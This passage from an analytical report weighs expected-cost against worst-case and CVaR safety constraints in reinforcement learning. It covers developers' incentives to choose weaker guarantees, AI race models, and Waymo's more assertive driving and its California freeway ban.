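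But running closer to the limit makes testing harder. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.2% has about a three in four chance of passing the 150-episode test for a 2% limit. A policy with a true rate of 1.5% needs roughly 2,000 episodes for an even chance of passing an equally strict test. Leaving some of the allowed risk unused may be worthwhile when each test is expensive.

No method can remove the loss caused by the constraint itself. Kim and Jang could separate this loss from the effect of estimation error in the sepsis simulator because they knew the true outcome and cost of every strategy. When the chance rule used these true values, its outcomes were on average 14.3 points worse than those of the best strategy whose average cost was within the budget. When they added random errors of about 30% to the values, the loss rose to 18.0 points. Perfect estimates would recover only 3.7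 of those 18 points. A longer list of strategies might recover some more, because the chosen strategy often left part of the tolerated risk unused.

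## Does the lost return lead developers to choose weaker guarantees?

A developer who replaces a worst-case constraint with an expected-cost one keeps the extra return, while other people bear part of the harm when an episode exceeds the limit. Buyers who see only the average cost have no reason to pay more for the stronger guarantee, so the developer has an incentive to choose the weaker one. The evidence that this incentive exists is much better than the evidence that developers act on it.

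### When the weaker guarantee pays

In the two-step task from Yang and colleagues, moving from the worst-case to the expected-cost constraint raises the best return from 1 to 1.95 and the probability of exceeding the limit from 0 to 0.95. Suppose each violation does harm worth 5 units of return, and the developer bears a tenth of it in repairs, compensation and lost customers. The developer gains 0.95 in return and loses 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, a net gain of 0.475. Everyone else loses 0.95 × 4.5 = 4.275, so the combined total for the developer and everyone else falls by 3.80.

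| Harm per violation | Developer's gain from the weaker constraint | Combined gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.475 | −3.80 |
| 20 | −0.95 | −18.05 |

The developer's interest conflicts with the general interest when a violation does harm worth between 1 and 10. Below 1, the extra return is worth more than the harm, so the weaker constraint is better overall, though perhaps not for the people harmed. Above 10, a tenth of the harm is enough to make the developer prefer the worst-case constraint.

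More generally, the weaker constraint pays the developer if

extra return / extra probability of a violation > developer's share of the harm from one violation

In the two-step task the left-hand side is 1. In the maze where the guard takes 20 points and appears in 10% of episodes, the short path earns ten more points, which is 100 points for every meeting with the guard. The developer would do better with the long path only if its share of the harm from one meeting exceeded 100 points. With a guard in 1% of episodes, the threshold would be 1,000. The rarer the danger, the more the developer has to lose from each occurrence to be deterred, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

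The argument assumes that return is worth money, but a simulated robot's reward may not be. Developers also see only the measured loss, which can be larger than the loss the constraint requires. Someone who saw WCSAC lose 64% of the return on Keswani and colleagues' PointGoal task might well drop the CVaR constraint, even though that agent left most of its permitted risk unused. Better training would remove the part of the incentive that comes from this excess loss.

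Developers can also take on the extra risk without deciding to, by using the standard method of training on expected cost. Yang and colleagues point out that this method favors a policy with higher return and more variable cost over one with lower return and steadier cost, as long as both meet the limit on average.

### What an average hides

In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains expected cost, met the limit of 15 with an average cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. A buyer comparing average costs would rank it the safest of three agents, ahead of CPO at 16.3 and SAC without any constraint at 21.7. The order reverses when the agents are ranked by their worst tenth of episodes, where SAC averaged 56.5 and CPO 58.3.

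Yang and colleagues describe WCSAC at α = 0.9 as close to SAC-Lagrangian, based on training curves that show average cost and the rate at which cost builds up per step. But in the tests after training, the average cost in WCSAC's worst tenth was 31.4, less than a quarter of SAC-Lagrangian's figure.

Suppose two companies sell agents for the two-step task, one with a return of 1.95 and the other with a return of 1. Both companies advertise an average cost within the limit. The second agent stays within the limit in every episode, but it is worse on the published figures.

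The seller of an agent with a stronger guarantee could publish the share of episodes that exceed the limit, and buyers might then grow suspicious of competitors who don't. This works only if buyers understand the figure and can check it, and checking a very low violation rate takes thousands of episodes. Benchmarks help little, because scoring rules like CRAX's give an agent no credit for making its worst episodes milder.

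### What researchers choose, and the reasons they give

Kushwaha and colleagues call expected cumulative constraints the most common type. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists representative work under seven formulations, and counting the entries in its main table gives:

| What the constraint limits | Entries |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 22 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 |
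| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | 4 |
| Total cost, with probability one | 2 |
| Cost at each step, with probability one | 10 |

Of the 46 entries Wachi and colleagues list, 30 limit an expected value. CVaR is not among the seven formulations. They chose the entries as examples, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field. Still, a quarter of the entries require safety with probability one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers avoid strict guarantees whenever those guarantees reduce return.

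The surveys attribute the popularity of expected cost mainly to convenience. Wachi and colleagues note that it combines easily with reward in Lagrange-multiplier methods. Kushwaha and colleagues add that it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theory, whereas risk measures such as CVaR usually break the linear structure that makes these problems tractable. Wachi and colleagues do mention that constraints that must hold with probability one usually lower reward, but they present this as a drawback to weigh against the level of safety a task needs, not as the reason most people use other constraints.

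The available software can also affect which constraint developers choose. Wachi and colleagues say in their survey that the easiest option is to use an algorithm from an established open-source package. These packages mostly cover the expected-cost and worst-case constraints on total cost, and according to the survey's table they include none of the listed chance-constrained algorithms. A developer who is short of time may therefore choose a constraint that the packages support without comparing returns.

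*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of researchers choosing a risk level for its performance. They compared their method with WCSAC on Yang and colleagues' navigation task, with a limit of 8, and ran WCSAC only at α = 0.9. They describe this setting as almost risk-neutral and as the best "in both reward and cost". In Yang and colleagues' results, it had the highest return of the three risk levels but also the highest average cost.

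At α = 0.9, any agent with an average cost of 7.2 or less is certain to meet a CVaR limit of 8, so the experiment labelled CVaR tests something very close to an expected-cost constraint. However, Jiang and colleagues were choosing a setting for a competing method, and it is good practice to run a competitor at its best. They left out chance constraints because they knew of no existing method to compare with.

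Their training rule is better evidence. For every episode that exceeds the limit, it subtracts a weight times the episode's total cost from the return. Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite weight enforces the worst-case constraint, and that a large enough finite weight enforces the expected-cost or chance constraint. The algorithm never raises the weight during training. To avoid overly conservative policies, it cuts the weight by 5% whenever no recent episode has exceeded the limit, until the weight reaches a floor.

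In some of their tests the weight started at 2 and had a floor of 0.1. With these settings in the two-step task, the best policy would at first stay within the limit, because the second move earns one extra unit but brings a penalty of twice the weight. After 28 cuts the weight would be below 0.5, and the best policy would move twice in every episode. That violates even the expected-cost constraint, and the weight stays too low. One version of their algorithm also screens actions by estimated cost, which might prevent this.

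Jiang and colleagues were trying to meet an expected-cost constraint in those tests, so they were not abandoning a stricter guarantee. But the rule does put less emphasis on safety when safety results are good, in order to increase return.

There is therefore little direct evidence that anyone chooses a constraint because of the return it would lose. The only examples are one remark about a competing method and one training rule, both from university researchers. The claim that companies make the same choice for products is an inference from their incentives.

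### What competition could add

Economists and AI governance researchers have modelled a broader version of the problem, in which safety slows a developer down and rivals are close behind. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains in restating the model.

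A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning would be less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader is secure as long as

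s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time. With e = 0.5, it can maintain 0.6. If the top two teams are equally capable, the safety level drops to zero.

This also shows why more teams increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that knowing more about rivals raises the danger, which it calls surprising.

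Later models change who bears the harm and how the race unfolds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback that hurts only themselves and becomes more likely the more often they skip precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. They can go on racing indefinitely only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

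So secrecy reduces the danger in one model and increases it in another. A likely reason is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can hold back as long as their rival does, and for that they need to see what the rival is doing.

Methods that lose less return would help in the two-step calculation, because the developer would compare a smaller gain with the same harm. Competition makes their effect less certain. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. The full paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents another model of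 this trade-off and similarly suggests that technical safety research alone may not be enough. A developer could use a better training method to tighten its guarantee, or keep the guarantee and take the extra return.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. These results support the idea that competition can weaken safety, but they come from a game whose rules made unsafe development faster.

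All the models also make that assumption. None of them includes a choice between an average limit and a CVaR limit, so they apply to constraints only by analogy, and only where the stricter constraint lowers return. On a task where it doesn't, a developer gains nothing in the race by weakening it.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, illustrates the commercial pressure to make cars less cautious. Its cars used to be extremely deferential, but *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, 2025) reported in June 2025 that they had begun to do things such as rolling forward at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had quite cleared the road. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which he called "really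 necessary" for expanding in San Francisco.

Bindley's interviews also show who gains and who bears the risk. One regular customer had avoided taking Waymos downtown after a car got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle, and she now rides there happily. A pedestrian, who pays Waymo nothing, was startled when a car accelerated as soon as he had passed the front of it, and he preferred the old behaviour.

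This doesn't show that Waymo weakened a safety guarantee. Ludwick argues that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In his example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck can now cross a double yellow line to get around it. A car that keeps waiting behind the truck resembles the overcautious agents in the maze, and making it more assertive may use up slack without breaking any limit. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said the company had deliberately made the cars more assertive but had not set out to make them bend rules. None of these reports describes the constraints that Waymo's software enforces.

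Waymo's average figures were good. Bindley reports that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver and, by the company's count, had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, in the newspaper's analysis of federal data, Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

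California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways anyway on 11 November 2026. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports the incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May.

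Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not include them. The DMV nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. In constraint terms, the department counted entries into these zones, while the company's statistics counted crashes, and the department tolerated very few violations. Both judgements can be right, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to road workers.

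California's decision to bar Waymo robotaxis from freeways is not evidence that Waymo chose a weak guarantee to increase its return. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. A strict constraint gives little protection if the car can't detect that it is violating the constraint. The reports also don't link the freeway incidents to the more assertive driving in cities.

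### What favours stricter guarantees

Regulators can penalize a violation even when nobody is hurt. After California barred Waymo from freeways, the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that this could change the routes, the length of rides and the price compared with Uber or Lyft. The bar stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. CBS News reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections, so the threat of losing freeway access did not prevent them.

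A small calculation shows how long a suspension has to be. Suppose every violation in the two-step task takes the agent out of service for n episodes. The expected-cost agent's average return falls from 1.95 to

1.95 / (1 + 0.95n)

At n = 1 this equals 1, the return of the worst-case agent, so losing one episode per violation cancels the advantage. Suspensions must be much longer when violations are rare. If a risky policy earns 10% more than a safe one and causes a violation once in 1,000 episodes, the suspension must last more than 100 episodes for the safe policy to earn more. If the regulator notices only one violation in ten, it must last more than 1,000.

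Liability works by making the developer bear more of the harm. In the two-step example with harm of 5, the developer prefers the worst-case constraint once it bears more than a fifth of the harm. For rare and very large harms, liability has less effect if the developer would go bankrupt before paying.

Insurance can restore some of that force, because a premium makes the developer pay for a rare loss in advance. The insurer must be able to judge the risk before claims arrive. Sellers, in *Robotaxi hooligans*, expects underwriters to watch Waymo's more assertive driving closely, but does not show that premiums have changed how the cars drive. The law also had a gap when Bindley wrote in December 2025. California police could not ticket a driverless car, though a new law was about to change this.

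An insurer with many independent clients cares mainly about average losses. So liability and insurance can make a developer pay for harm without giving it any reason to prefer CVaR to expected cost. If harm rises in proportion to cost, limiting the average cost is enough. Stricter constraints are worthwhile when one very bad episode does more harm than many slightly bad ones with the same total cost.

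The effect of reputation depends on the chance of being found out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this chance in a race model where developers divide a market in proportion to their speed and an unsafe developer who is exposed earns nothing. Suppose unsafe development is 50% faster and precautions cost a tenth of the market's value. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns 50% − 10% = 40% of that value, while an unsafe one earns 60% if it isn't exposed. Safety is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above one in three, ignoring any prize for finishing first. Videos of a robotaxi trying to pass the highway patrol spread quickly, but an agent that exceeds a cost limit inside a warehouse or a power grid may never attract attention.

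Customers push for stricter guarantees when they share the danger. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée in May when it drove through a construction zone, pursued by police, and he told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. A low average crash rate is little comfort to a passenger like him. Other passengers told Bindley they prefer a Waymo because it never gets distracted by a phone, so concern for safety can also increase demand. A delivery robot's customers are at home waiting for their parcels, so they have less reason to ask how close it comes to pedestrians in the worst case.
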